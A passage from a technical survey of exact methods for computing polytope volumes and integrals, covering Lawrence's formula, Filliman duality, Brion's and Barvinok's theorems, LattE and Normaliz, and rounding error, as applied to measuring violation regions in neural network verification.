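$$[x \ge \tfrac34,\ x+y \ge 1] - [x \ge \tfrac34,\ y > x] - [x > 1,\ x+y \ge 1] + [x > 1,\ y > x].$$

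*Exact Euler Maclaurin formulas for simple lattice polytopes* describes the same construction in terms of edges. At each vertex, we reverse some of the edge directions so that they all point roughly the same way. Varchenko found this decomposition independently, and Haase calls it polar decomposition. (Brion's theorem, the subject of the next section, leaves the edges as they are and works with generating functions instead of volumes.)

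Forward cones are unbounded, so Lawrence cuts each of them off at $f(x) \le t$, with $t$ large enough to keep all of $P$. Inside the forward cone at $v$, let $y_i = |b_i - a_i \cdot x|$ for each tight inequality. Then $f(x) = f(v) + \sum |\gamma_i|\, y_i$, and the conditions on the cut cone are

$$y_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i |\gamma_i|\, y_i \le t - f(v).$$

This is a corner simplex with legs of length $(t - f(v))/|\gamma_i|$ along the axes, so its volume is the product of these lengths divided by $d!$. Going back from $y$ to $x$ divides the volume by $|\det A_v|$. Hence, for every sufficiently large $t$,

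$$\mathrm{vol}(P) = \sum_v (-1)^{e(v)}\, \frac{(t - f(v))^d}{d!\ |\det A_v|\ |\gamma_1 \cdots \gamma_d|}.$$

The right-hand side is a polynomial in $t$ that has the same value for all large $t$, so it is constant and we may set $t = 0$. This leaves $(-f(v))^d$ in the numerator. Since $d - e(v)$ of the $\gamma_i$ are negative, the signs combine to give the original formula.

### Cutting through the polytope

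If $t$ is too small for the cut to keep all of $P$, the forward cones still give a useful volume. The cones with $f(v) \ge t$ contribute nothing, and the others add up to the volume of the part of $P$ where $f(x) \le t$. For the unit cube and a vector $c$ with positive entries, this gives

$$\mathrm{vol}\{x \in [0,1]^d : c \cdot x \le t\} = \frac{1}{d!\ c_1 \cdots c_d} \sum_{c \cdot v < t} (-1)^{|v|}\, (t - c \cdot v)^d,$$

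where $v$ runs over the cube's vertices and $|v|$ is the number of ones in $v$. With $d = 3$, $c = (1,1,1)$ and $t = 3/2$, the vertex $000$ contributes $27/8$ and its three neighbours contribute $-1/8$ each. Dividing the total of $3$ by $3!$ gives $1/2$, as it should by symmetry. A verifier can use this formula when a single linear region fills the whole input box and the property is one inequality. If some $c_i$ is negative, we first replace $x_i$ with $1 - x_i$.

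The same decomposition is behind Lawrence's result that the denominator of a volume can be too long to write down in polynomial time. Instead of cutting off the cube's forward cones, Lawrence applies the map $x \mapsto x/(1 + u \cdot x)$ with $u = (1/2, 1/4, \dots, 1/2^d)$, which turns each of them into a simplex. The cube becomes another polytope with $2d$ facets, whose volume is

$$\frac{2^{(d^2+3d)/2}}{d!} \sum_{N=2^d}^{2^{d+1}-1} \frac{\pm 1}{N}.$$

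In the plane this is $16 \left(\tfrac14 - \tfrac15 - \tfrac16 + \tfrac17\right) = \tfrac{44}{105}$. Each prime between $2^d$ and $2^{d+1}$ divides only one of the numbers $N$, so it can't cancel and must divide the final denominator. For $d = 20$ there are 73,586 such primes, all above a million. The denominator therefore has more than 440,000 digits, although the polytope has only 40 inequalities.

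### What the sum costs

A single Gaussian elimination finds both $\gamma$ and $\det A_v$ in on the order of $d^3$ operations. If we already have the $n$ vertices and their tight inequalities, the total is of order $d^3 n$. But a 10-dimensional region with 30 inequalities can have as many as 63,756 vertices, by the general upper bound that Lawrence quotes.

The elimination is unnecessary if the program finds the vertices with the simplex method. The bottom row of the simplex tableau, the table of numbers that the method updates at each step, already contains $f(v)$ and the $\gamma_i$. The determinant is the product of the pivots so far, apart from its sign. Lawrence demonstrates this on the pentagon

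$$x, y \ge 0, \qquad -x + y \le 2, \qquad y \le 4, \qquad 3x + 2y \le 15,$$

with $f = x + y$. Starting at the origin and going round the pentagon, the terms are $0$, $-75/2$, $361/6$, $-9$ and $-1$, which add up to the area of $38/3$. The largest term is almost five times the area. In high dimension, the ratio can be so large that floating-point arithmetic loses every correct digit.

The program needs to keep only a running total, so it can discard each vertex after use. This makes the formula a good match for reverse search, which doesn't store vertices either.

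### Vertices on more than $d$ facets

At a non-simple vertex, more than $d$ inequalities are tight, so $A_v$ has too many rows and $\gamma$ is not unique. We can fix this by shifting the inequalities by tiny amounts, which splits the vertex into several simple ones. As the shifts shrink to zero, the new vertices return to $v$, but each keeps its own set of $d$ inequalities and therefore its own term. To avoid changing any numbers in a program, Lawrence uses a lexicographic rule from linear programming that selects the same sets of inequalities as infinitely small shifts would.

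Haase describes the choice geometrically. The normals of the tight inequalities generate the normal cone at $v$. Triangulating this cone splits it into smaller cones with $d$ generators each, and the formula has one term for every smaller cone. Different shifts can lead to different triangulations, but Haase proves that the vertex's total contribution is always the same.

Haase's example is a pyramid with its apex at the origin and its base corners at $(\pm1, \pm1, 1)$. Four facets meet at the apex. If we move two opposite sides slightly outwards, the apex becomes a short ridge with a simple vertex at each end. Moving the other two sides instead gives a ridge in the perpendicular direction. With $c = (4,2,4)$ and $q = 1$, the two vertices of one ridge contribute $1/48$ and $1/720$, and those of the other contribute $1/72$ and $1/120$. Both pairs sum to $1/45$. The four base corners contribute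 $59/45$, so the volume is $60/45 = 4/3$.

With $q = 0$, the extra plane passes through the apex and both of its terms vanish, whichever ridge we choose. This removes the difficulty when only one vertex is non-simple.

From dimension 3 upwards, every vertex of a cross-polytope is non-simple. Each vertex lies on $2^{d-1}$ facets, whose normals are arranged like the corners of a $(d-1)$-dimensional cube, so splitting the vertex means triangulating that cube. The octahedron needs two terms at each of its six vertices, or 12 in total, while ordinary triangulation needs four tetrahedra. In dimension 8, each of the 16 vertices needs at least 1,493 terms, the size of the smallest triangulation of the 7-dimensional cube. The total is at least 23,888 terms, compared with 128 simplices for ordinary triangulation.

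### Filliman duality

Filliman discovered a more general relationship that includes the triangulation of normal cones. Suppose the origin lies inside $P$, and let $P^\circ$ be the polar polytope of $P$, which is the dual that Qhull uses. A simplex $\Delta$ whose vertices are among the dual points $a/b$ corresponds to $d+1$ inequalities, and their hyperplanes enclose a simplex $\Delta^\circ$ in the original space.

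By Filliman's theorem, the simplices $\Delta$ of a triangulation of $P^\circ$ correspond to simplices $\Delta^\circ$ that form a signed decomposition of $P$, provided that no facet hyperplane of any $\Delta$ passes through the origin. The sign of $\Delta^\circ$ is $+1$ if an even number of the facet hyperplanes of $\Delta$ separate $\Delta$ from the origin, and $-1$ if an odd number do.

For the trapezoid with $(7/8, 1/2)$ as the origin, the polar polytope is the quadrilateral with corners $(8,0)$, $(-8/3, 8/3)$, $(-8,0)$ and $(-8/3,-8/3)$. The vertical diagonal divides it into two triangles:

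- The triangle on the right contains the origin, so its sign is $+1$. Its corners correspond to the sides $x=1$, $y=x$ and $x+y=1$, which enclose a triangle of area $1/4$.
- The vertical diagonal separates the triangle on the left from the origin, so its sign is $-1$. Its corners correspond to $y=x$, $x=3/4$ and $x+y=1$, which enclose a triangle of area $1/16$.

The result is $1/4 - 1/16 = 3/16$. In the small network, this is the whole right-hand region minus the part where the output is below $1/2$. The horizontal diagonal would not work because it passes through the origin. It joins the points for the parallel sides $x = 3/4$ and $x = 1$, and two parallel lines plus a third can't enclose a triangle.

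Kuperberg's *A generalization of Filliman duality* gives a short proof, which first shows that the signed sum is the same for every triangulation of $P^\circ$. Any two triangulations are connected by steps that split a simplex in two or reverse such a split, so it is enough to check that a split leaves the sum unchanged.

We can then choose whichever triangulation is convenient. For a point inside $P$, take one that uses only the corners of $P^\circ$. The simplex that contains the origin corresponds to a simplex that contains all of $P$, and every other $\Delta^\circ$ lies on the far side of one of $P$'s own facets. The point is therefore counted exactly once. A point outside $P$ violates some inequality. Triangulate $P^\circ$ by joining the corner for that inequality to the facets that don't contain it. Every $\Delta^\circ$ then satisfies the inequality, so none of them contains the point.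 (Kuperberg deals with special positions, where a hyperplane passes through the origin, by moving the origin slightly.)

Lawrence's formula corresponds to triangulating the boundary of $P^\circ$ and joining every piece to the interior point $c/t$. This point represents the inequality $c \cdot x \le t$, so the resulting simplices correspond to the forward cones cut off at $t$. As $t$ grows, the point approaches the origin and the truncated cones approach the full cones. If $P$ is simple, each facet of $P^\circ$ is already a simplex and gives the only term for its vertex. Otherwise, some facets need triangulating, which is the same as triangulating the normal cones.

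### Normaliz's four steps

Normaliz applies this duality to the cone over $P$, which has $P$ as its cross-section at height 1. The inequalities generate the dual cone, whose cross-section has the same structure as the polar polytope. The linear form that measures height, which Bruns calls the degree, plays the role of the origin. The computation has four steps:

1. Triangulate the dual cone.
2. Extract the triangulation of its boundary. A facet inside the dual cone belongs to two pieces of the triangulation, while one on the boundary belongs to only one. Normaliz therefore lists the facets of all the pieces and discards those that occur twice.
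3. Choose a centre inside the dual cone, in a position where none of the hyperplanes in the next step contains the degree.
4. Join the centre to every piece of the boundary. Each of the resulting cones gives a simplex in the original space, and the program adds up their volumes with the signs from Filliman's rule.

The triangulation from step 1 would give fewer terms, but it often breaks the rule about hyperplanes through the origin. It always does for a cube, because the polar polytope is a cross-polytope, and any triangulation of it without extra points uses a diagonal through its centre, which is the origin.

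The boundary pieces in step 2 correspond to the vertices of $P$, but Normaliz never has to compute or store the vertices themselves. The number of pieces is the number of terms in the final sum. Dividing Bruns's figures for this number by the number of vertices shows how much the non-simple vertices add:

| Polytope | Inequalities | Vertices | Terms | Terms per vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-dimensional cube | 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1 |
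| PlurVsRunoff, 5 candidates | 125 | 80,912,472 | 93,749,784 | 1.2 |
| Condorcet, 5 candidates | 124 | 290,064 | 6,572,904 | 23 |
| Birkhoff polytope, $6 \times 6$ | 36 | 720 | 933,120 | 1,296 |

The points of the Birkhoff polytope are the square matrices with non-negative entries whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Even 1,296 terms per vertex is manageable here because there are so few vertices.

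In step 3, a centre with small coordinates is likely to lie on a forbidden hyperplane, while large coordinates slow the arithmetic. Normaliz uses the fact that the degree lies on the hyperplane through the centre and a facet of a boundary piece exactly when the centre lies on the hyperplane through the degree and that facet. The program can therefore do the test with the degree as the centre, and the degree usually has small coordinates. It takes two candidate vectors and checks that no forbidden hyperplane contains both. Some combination of the two is then a valid centre.

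In step 4, Normaliz doesn't have to invert a matrix for every term, because many of the cones come from the same piece of the original triangulation, and any two cones from the same piece share a facet. After inverting the matrix for one of them, Normaliz gets the determinants and heights for the others by an update that takes on the order of $d^2$ multiplications instead of $d^3$.

### One formula for simplices and cones

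Ordinary triangulation adds up bounded simplices, while Lawrence's proof adds up unbounded cones. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Algebraic Volume for Polytope Arise from Ehrhart Theory*, derive both methods from a single formula. Like Normaliz, they take the cone over $P$ in $d+1$ dimensions. They then write it as a signed sum of cones with $d+1$ generators each. If a cone's generators are $(\nu_j, m_j)$, where $m_j$ is the height, its contribution to the volume is its sign times

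$$\frac{|\det|}{d!} \cdot \text{the constant term of } \prod_{j=1}^{d+1} \frac{1}{m_j - (\beta \cdot \nu_j)\, z}$$

when we expand the product in powers of $z$. Here $\det$ is the determinant of the generators, and $\beta$ is any vector for which none of the factors in the denominator is identically zero.

If all the generators have height 1, we can choose $\beta = 0$, and the contribution is the usual simplex volume. For a vertex cone, one generator is $(v, 1)$ and the others are the edge directions at height 0. The constant term then gives Lawrence's formula with $c = \beta$ and $q = 0$. (The version that Xin and colleagues print for $Ax \le b$ has $(-\beta \cdot v)^d$ in the numerator, which gives the wrong sign in odd dimensions. For the interval from 1 to 2, it gives a length of $-1$.)

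The formula also covers shapes between these extremes, such as a strip that is unbounded in one direction. The trapezoid is the strip below its top side minus the strip below its bottom side. The generators for the top strip are $(3/4, 3/4, 1)$, $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(0, -1, 0)$, with a determinant of absolute value $1/4$. With $\beta = (2,1)$, the product is

$$\frac{1}{\left(1 - \tfrac94 z\right)(1 - 3z)\, z},$$

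and its constant term is $\tfrac94 + 3 = \tfrac{21}{4}$. The contribution is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac{21}{4} = \tfrac{21}{32}$. The bottom strip contributes $-\tfrac{15}{32}$ in the same way, so the area comes from two terms instead of four. These are also the areas of the two strips we found above the line $2x+y=0$.

Xin and colleagues use the dual cone, as Normaliz does, to handle both simple and simplicial polytopes. They call all existing methods "hopelessly impractical" for one class or the other. That is too strong for moderate dimensions, where HOT works on both cubes and cross-polytopes.

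## Generating functions of cones: Brion, Barvinok and LattE

Brion's theorem expresses the integral of $e^{c \cdot x}$ over a polytope as a sum over its vertices, as Lawrence's formula does for the volume. The method extends to integrals of polynomials, which a verifier needs when some inputs are more likely than others. It is also the basis of an algorithm that counts the integer points in a polytope.

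### Brion's theorem

For a polytope $P$ and a vector $c$, let

$$I(P) = \int_P e^{c \cdot x}\, dx.$$

The integral of $e^{cx}$ over the interval from 0 to 3 is $(e^{3c} - 1)/c$, and each endpoint contributes one term. The integral from 0 to infinity is $-1/c$, and the integral from minus infinity to 3 is $e^{3c}/c$. The first is finite only for negative $c$ and the second only for positive $c$. We therefore can't add the integrals themselves for any $c$, but the two formulas add up to the integral over the interval for every $c$ except 0.

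Michel Brion proved in 1988 that this works for every polytope:

$$I(P) = \sum_v I(v + C_v),$$

where $v + C_v$ is the tangent cone at the vertex $v$, and $I$ on the right stands for the formula even where the integral is infinite. If the cone is simplicial, meaning that it has exactly $d$ edge directions $u_1, \dots, u_d$, the formula is

$$I(v + C_v) = e^{c \cdot v}\, \frac{|\det(u_1, \dots, u_d)|}{(-c \cdot u_1) \cdots (-c \cdot u_d)}.$$

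This is a product of $d$ one-dimensional integrals, one along each edge, and the determinant corrects for the angles between the edges.

The theorem follows from Gram's relation, which writes $P$ as an alternating sum of the tangent cones of all its faces. The tangent cone of an edge or a larger face contains a whole line. If we shift such a cone by a vector $w$ along the line, the cone stays the same but its integral is multiplied by $e^{c \cdot w}$. The only value consistent with this is zero, so only the cones at the vertices are left. For the interval, the cone that drops out is the whole number line. Beck, Haase and Sottile use the same shift in their short proof of the version for integer points, in *Theorems of Brion, Lawrence, and Varchenko on rational generating functions for cones*. Brion's own proof relied on advanced algebraic geometry.

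### Reading off the volume

To get the volume, we replace $c$ with $tc$ and expand both sides in powers of $t$. The constant term on the left is $\mathrm{vol}(P)$. On the right, every cone has a factor $t^{-d}$ from its denominator, so its constant term comes from the degree-$d$ term of the exponential, which is $(c \cdot v)^d/d!$. For a polytope whose tangent cones are all simplicial, this gives

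$$\mathrm{vol}(P) = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_v \frac{(c \cdot v)^d\ |\det(u_1, \dots, u_d)|}{(-c \cdot u_1) \cdots (-c \cdot u_d)}.$$

For the unit square and $c = (1,2)$, all the determinants have absolute value 1:

| Vertex | Edge directions | $c \cdot v$ | Denominator | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ | 0 | $2$ | $0$ |
| $(1,0)$ | $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ | 1 | $-2$ | $-1/4$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $(1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ | 2 | $-2$ | $-1$ |
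| $(1,1)$ | $(-1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ | 3 | $2$ | $9/4$ |

The terms add up to 1.

The right-hand side also has terms in $t^{-d}, \dots, t^{-1}$, and these must cancel because the left-hand side has none. So if we replace the power $d$ in the numerator with any power from 0 to $d-1$, the sum must be zero. For the square, power 0 gives $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 0$. A program can compute the power-0 sum along with the volume with almost no extra computation, and the sum will not be zero if exactly one vertex is missing.

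For a simple polytope, the volume formula is Lawrence's sum with $q = 0$. If we scale each edge direction so that its inequality gains one unit of slack, then $-c \cdot u_i$ equals Lawrence's $\gamma_i$, and the determinant of the edge directions has absolute value $1/|\det A_v|$. Reversing an edge direction only changes the sign of a cone's formula, so the forward cones and the tangent cones give the same numbers. Haase shows that the two theorems are equivalent in this sense for simple polytopes.

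The methods differ at a non-simple vertex, where we split the tangent cone into simplicial cones, whereas the extension of Lawrence's formula splits the normal cone. For the 8-dimensional cross-polytope, the cross-section of each tangent cone is a 7-dimensional cross-polytope, which splits into 64 simplices. The 16 vertices therefore need 1,024 terms in total, compared with at least 23,888 when we split the normal cones.

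### Counting whole-number points

Brion's theorem also holds for sums. Instead of integrating an exponential, we write one monomial for each whole-number point, such as $z_1^3 z_2$ for the point $(3,1)$, and add them up. The result is the generating function of the points. For the interval from 0 to 3, the two half-lines give

$$\frac{1}{1-z} + \frac{z^3}{1 - z^{-1}} = 1 + z + z^2 + z^3.$$

Setting $z = 1$ on the right-hand side gives 4, the number of points. Both fractions on the left-hand side have a zero denominator at $z = 1$, so a program has to take a limit.

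The hard part is to write down the generating function of a single cone. Take a simplicial cone with its apex at the origin, whose generators $u_i$ are whole-number vectors with no common factor in their entries. Its generating function is

$$\frac{\sum_{p \in \Pi} z^p}{(1 - z^{u_1}) \cdots (1 - z^{u_d})},$$

where $\Pi$ is the slanted box of points $\sum \lambda_i u_i$ with $0 \le \lambda_i < 1$, and the sum is over its whole-number points. There are exactly $|\det(u_1, \dots, u_d)|$ of them, a number called the index of the cone. For the cone spanned by $(1,0)$ and $(1,m)$, they are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1), \dots, (1,m-1)$, so the index is $m$. If $m$ has 20 digits, the cone is easy to write down but the numerator is far too long.

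A cone of index 1 is *unimodular*, and its numerator has only one term. Cutting the cone into unimodular pieces takes $m$ pieces. Each of the points $(1,0), (1,1), \dots, (1,m)$ lies in some piece and is a sum of that piece's generators. Every generator has a first coordinate of at least 1, so the sum has only one summand and the point is itself a generator. The pieces therefore have at least $m+1$ different rays, which requires at least $m$ pieces.

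If we allow subtraction, two unimodular cones are enough for any $m$:

$$\mathrm{cone}\{(1,0),(1,m)\} = \mathrm{cone}\{(1,0),(0,1)\} - \mathrm{cone}\{(1,m),(0,1)\}.$$

The first is the whole quadrant, and the second is the part of it above the line $y = mx$. (The subtraction also removes the ray through $(1,m)$, which belongs to the original cone. We have to add it back when counting lattice points, but not when computing area, since a ray has no area.) *An Invitation to Ehrhart Theory* (2014) gives a three-dimensional example, the cone spanned by $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,a)$, which is a signed sum of three unimodular cones however large $a$ is.

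### Barvinok's algorithm

In 1994 Alexander Barvinok showed how to find such a signed sum for every simplicial cone:

1. Let $D > 1$ be the index of the cone. Find a nonzero whole-number vector $w = \alpha_1 u_1 + \dots + \alpha_d u_d$ with $|\alpha_i| \le D^{-1/d}$ for every $i$. If none of the $\alpha_i$ is positive, use $-w$ instead.
2. For each nonzero $\alpha_i$, form a new cone by replacing $u_i$ with $w$. Its sign is the sign of $\alpha_i$, and its index is $|\alpha_i| D$, which is at most $D^{(d-1)/d}$.
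3. Repeat for every new cone whose index is above 1.

In the two-dimensional example, $w = (0,1)$ has coefficients $-1/m$ and $1/m$. Both new cones have index 1, so the algorithm stops after one round.

Minkowski's theorem on convex bodies guarantees that a suitable $w$ exists. Programs look for it with the Lenstra-Lenstra-Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which finds short lattice vectors, though not always the shortest. The index falls very quickly, and Köppe (2006), in *A primal Barvinok algorithm based on irrational decompositions*, quotes a bound on the number of rounds that grows only as $\log\log D$. For an index of $10^{12}$ in dimension 5, the bound is 17 rounds.

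Each round can turn one cone into $d$. The bound on the number of rounds limits the total number of cones to a power of $\log D$, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time when the dimension is fixed. But the exponent, $\log d / \log\frac{d}{d-1}$, is about 7 in dimension 5 and 22 in dimension 10.

The first implementation, LattE, came ten years after Barvinok's paper. Tao, Xin and Zhang (2025), in *Closed-Form Decomposition for Simplicial Cones and PDBarv Algorithm for Lattice Point Counting*, ran it on single cones with random generators. LattE produced between 1,900 and 2,900 unimodular cones in dimension 4, but about 16 million in dimension 7, which took 33 minutes. Their own algorithm switches between a cone and its dual, depending on which has the smaller index, and chooses $w$ by a different measure of length. It produced about 9 million cones in dimension 7.

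Most of these cones appear near the end, when the algorithm breaks up cones whose index is small. Köppe stops earlier and lists the points in the slanted box $\Pi$ instead. For one test polytope, stopping at index 500 and avoiding the dual cones reduced the number of cones from 466,540 to 3,381 and the time from 793 seconds to 13. That polytope is a simplex containing only 14 whole-number points, and its volume can be computed with a single determinant.

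### From counts to volume

If we enlarge a polytope by a factor $k$ and count its whole-number points, each point stands for roughly one unit cube, so the count divided by $k^d$ approaches the volume as $k$ grows. De Loera explains this with pictures of such cubes. The convergence is slow. The trapezoid enlarged by a factor of 100 contains 1,976 points, which gives an estimate of 0.1976 for an area of 0.1875.

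The exact volume comes from how the count depends on $k$. Eugène Ehrhart proved that if the vertices have whole-number coordinates, the count is a polynomial in $k$ of degree $d$ whose leading coefficient is the volume. Enlarging the trapezoid by a factor of 4 moves its vertices to $(3,1)$, $(3,3)$, $(4,4)$ and $(4,0)$. Scaling this larger trapezoid by $n = 0$, $1$ and $2$ gives counts of 1, 8 and 21. The quadratic through these values is $3n^2 + 4n + 1$, so the larger trapezoid has area 3, and the original has area $3/4^2 = 3/16$.

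With fractional vertices, the count is a quasi-polynomial. Its leading coefficient is always the area, but its lower coefficients vary periodically with $k$. For the original trapezoid, the count is $\tfrac{3}{16}k^2 + k + 1$ when $k$ is a multiple of 4, and $\tfrac{3}{16}k^2 + \tfrac78 k + \tfrac{15}{16}$ when $k$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4.

Barvinok's algorithm can therefore compute volumes, but it does far more work than necessary. In a generating function, the index determines how many terms the numerator has. In the integral, it is only a factor. The cone spanned by $(1,0)$ and $(1,m)$ has the integral

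$$\frac{m}{c_1(c_1 + m c_2)} = \frac{1}{c_1 c_2} - \frac{1}{c_2(c_1 + m c_2)}.$$

The right-hand side comes from the two unimodular cones and is no easier to evaluate than the left. For volume, we can stop decomposing once the cones are simplicial.

This shortcut solved a problem in voting theory. Researchers had used a full quasi-polynomial to find how often plurality voting and a plurality runoff elect different winners among three candidates, but the same calculation for four was too large for them. In *Software for exact integration of polynomials over polyhedra*, De Loera, Dutra and colleagues (2013) pointed out that only the leading coefficient matters for a large electorate, so a volume is enough. If all voting outcomes are equally likely, the probability of different winners is 12.33% for three candidates and 12.27% for four. The polytope for four candidates has 24 variables, and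 the computation took about a minute. For five candidates and 120 variables, De Loera and colleagues gave up after lrs had listed 12.5 million of the polytope's roughly 81 million vertices.

### LattE integrale's two routes

They used LattE integrale, a version of LattE released in 2011 that computes volumes and integrals as well as lattice-point counts. It uses exact fractions throughout. SageMath's *latte_int* package provides version 1.7.6.

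LattE users can compute a volume by triangulation or by cone decomposition. Triangulation uses the lifting method and adds up the determinants. Cone decomposition finds the tangent cone at every vertex, splits those that aren't simplicial, and applies the volume formula with a random $c$. If a denominator is zero, LattE restarts with another $c$. De Loera and colleagues guarantee the volumes only for full-dimensional polytopes, so a verifier should remove flat regions first.

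They compared the routes on random polytopes in dimensions 5 to 7. Triangulation was faster on convex hulls of random points, which are usually simplicial, and the cone route was faster on their duals, which are usually simple. In dimensions 3 and 4 the times were too close to show a pattern.

They also used a collection of polytopes compiled by Günter Ziegler. The table gives some of the times in seconds.

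| Polytope | $d$ | Vertices | Facets | Triangulation | Cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM_8-16 | 8 | 16 | 256 | 0.60 | 1.57 |
| its dual | 8 | 256 | 16 | unfinished | 0.15 |
| OA_7-18 | 7 | 18 | 146 | 0.82 | 3.36 |
| its dual | 7 | 146 | 18 | 1,828 | 14 |
| HC_7-64 | 7 | 64 | 78 | 76 | 13 |
| its dual | 7 | 78 | 64 | 762 | 62 |
| OA_9-33 | 9 | 33 | 1,870 | 649 | unfinished |

When a polytope has many more vertices than facets, triangulation can be much slower than the cone method. For the dual of OA_7-18, triangulation took half an hour and the cone method took 14 seconds. For polytopes with many more facets than vertices, the cone method was usually slower by a small factor, but it did not finish on OA_9-33.

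Linear regions of trained networks are usually simple, which favours the cone route, but the coordinates matter as well as the shape. The next table compares the cone route with vinci's HOT method on polytopes from vinci's test set. Times are in seconds and include finding the vertices.

| Polytope | LattE, cones | vinci, HOT |
|---|---|---|
| 14-dimensional cube | 7.9 | 150 |
| rh-10-25 (random inequalities) | 4,000 | 18 |
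| 9-dimensional cross-polytope | 2.4 | 1.6 |

LattE was 500 times slower on rh-10-25 than on the cube, although rh-10-25 has only 7,724 vertices and the cube has 16,384, so the number of terms can't explain the difference. LattE was probably slower because it had to work with much longer numbers. It first scales a polytope up until every vertex has integer coordinates, and when the vertices have thousands of unrelated denominators, the scaling factor is enormous. The inequalities defined by a trained network's weights look much more like random ones than like those of a cube, so a verifier should expect LattE to be slow on them.

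HOT avoids long numbers by rounding, which can make its computed volumes badly wrong. De Loera and colleagues tested it on cyclic polytopes, whose vertices have the form $(t, t^2, \dots, t^d)$ and therefore mix small and very large coordinates. HOT returned about 1,935,360 for a six-dimensional one with volume 2,211,840, and 0 for four of the five seven-dimensional ones. De Loera and colleagues left vinci's version of Lasserre's method out of the comparison because it gave wrong or even negative volumes for most of the test set.

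### Inputs that are not uniformly distributed

A volume gives the probability of a violation only if all inputs are equally likely. If the inputs have a non-uniform probability density $p(x)$, the probability is the integral of $p$ over the violating polytopes.

This can change the result a lot. Suppose the inputs of the small network have the density $2x$, so that large values of $x$ are more common. Each violating triangle has area $1/16$ and an average $x$ of $3/4$, so it contributes $2 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac{3}{32}$. The integral of $x$ over the trapezoid is $1/6$, so the trapezoid contributes $1/3$. The probability of a violation is then $25/48$, or 52%. With the density $2(1-x)$ it is $5/48$, or 10%. The violating set is the same in both cases and covers 31.25% of the square.

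For a polynomial density, LattE first writes each monomial as a combination of powers of linear forms, for example

$$xy = \tfrac12\left[(x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2\right].$$

It then integrates each power with one of two formulas. The cone formula comes from the same expansion as the volume formula, but uses the coefficient of $t^M$ instead of the constant term:

$$\int_P (c \cdot x)^M dx = \frac{M!}{(M+d)!} \sum_v \frac{(c \cdot v)^{M+d}\ |\det(u_1, \dots, u_d)|}{(-c \cdot u_1) \cdots (-c \cdot u_d)}.$$

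Here we can't choose $c$ freely, because it is part of the function we want to integrate. To integrate $x$ over the trapezoid we need $c = (1,0)$, which makes two of the edges produce a zero denominator. LattE gets round this by adding a small perturbation and expanding each term. With $c = (1, \varepsilon)$, the four fractions in the sum are, apart from parts that vanish as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0:

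| Vertex | Fraction |
|---|---|
| $(3/4, 1/4)$ | $\tfrac{27}{64}\,\tfrac1\varepsilon + \tfrac{27}{32}$ |
| $(3/4, 3/4)$ | $-\tfrac{27}{64}\,\tfrac1\varepsilon - \tfrac{27}{32}$ |
| $(1, 1)$ | $\tfrac1\varepsilon + 2$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $-\tfrac1\varepsilon - 1$ |

The $1/\varepsilon$ terms cancel, so the program needs to compute only the constant terms. These sum to 1, and multiplying by $1!/3!$ gives $1/6$.

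For a simplex $\Delta$ with vertices $v_0, \dots, v_d$, there is a formula that never divides by zero. Baldoni, Berline and colleagues (2008), in *How to Integrate a Polynomial over a Simplex*, prove that

$$\int_\Delta (c \cdot x)^M dx = \frac{d!\ M!}{(M+d)!}\, \mathrm{vol}(\Delta) \cdot \text{the coefficient of } t^M \text{ in } \prod_{i=0}^{d} \frac{1}{1 - t\,(c \cdot v_i)}.$$

For $M = 1$ the coefficient is the sum of the values $c \cdot v_i$. The integral of $x$ over the bottom violating triangle is therefore $\tfrac{2}{6} \cdot \tfrac{1}{16} \cdot \left(\tfrac12 + 1 + \tfrac34\right) = \tfrac{3}{64}$, half of the $\tfrac{3}{32}$ above.

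LattE can integrate a single power of a linear form quickly, taking 1.25 seconds on average for the 1,000th power over a simplex in 400 dimensions, but a density can require too many powers. The product $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_M$ breaks into $2^M - 1$ of them, so a density with one such factor for each input requires 1,023 powers for 10 inputs and over a billion for 30. The program has to integrate each power over every simplex or cone.

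Baldoni and colleagues show that integrating a polynomial over a simplex takes polynomial time if the degree is fixed, but is NP-hard if it isn't. Their hardness proof turns a graph into a quadratic polynomial whose maximum over a simplex gives the size of the largest clique, a set of vertices that are all connected to one another. The integral of a high enough power of this polynomial determines that size, which is known to be NP-hard to compute.

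At moderate degrees, exact integration can be faster than approximation. For products of ten linear factors over four-dimensional simplices, LattE took 0.42 seconds on average, while CUBPACK, a numerical integration program that refines its grid where necessary, took 54 seconds.

Many realistic densities, such as the normal distribution, are not polynomials. We can approximate them with a histogram, which is constant on each cell of a grid and so requires only volumes. But we have to cut every violating polytope along the grid, and with ten intervals per input, the grid has $10^{10}$ cells in dimension 10. A polynomial approximation needs no cuts. If it differs from the true density by at most $\delta$ everywhere in the input box, the computed probability of a violation is off by at most $\delta$ times the violating volume.

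## Rounding error, exact arithmetic and how to check a result

The formulas in the earlier sections are exact, but most programs evaluate them with numbers rounded to about sixteen digits. This rounding causes little error when a formula only adds the volumes of parts of the polytope, but it can ruin the result when a formula subtracts large numbers from one another.

### Cancellation on the unit square

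Apply Lawrence's formula to the unit square with $q = 0$ and $c = (1, \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and positive. The origin contributes nothing, and the vertices $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ contribute, in that order,

$$-\frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \;+\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{2\varepsilon} \;=\; 1.$$

The sum is 1 for every $\varepsilon$. Double precision, the usual sixteen-digit format, gives something else:

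| $\varepsilon$ | Size of the two large terms | Computed area |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | $5 \cdot 10^{7}$ | 1, with an error of about $10^{-8}$ |
| $10^{-12}$ | $5 \cdot 10^{11}$ | 1.0001 |
| $10^{-15}$ | $5 \cdot 10^{14}$ | 1.1 |
| $10^{-16}$ | $5 \cdot 10^{15}$ | roughly 0 |

In the last row, $1 + \varepsilon$ rounds to 1 because the next number above 1 in this format is about $1 + 2.2 \cdot 10^{-16}$. The two large terms then cancel completely.

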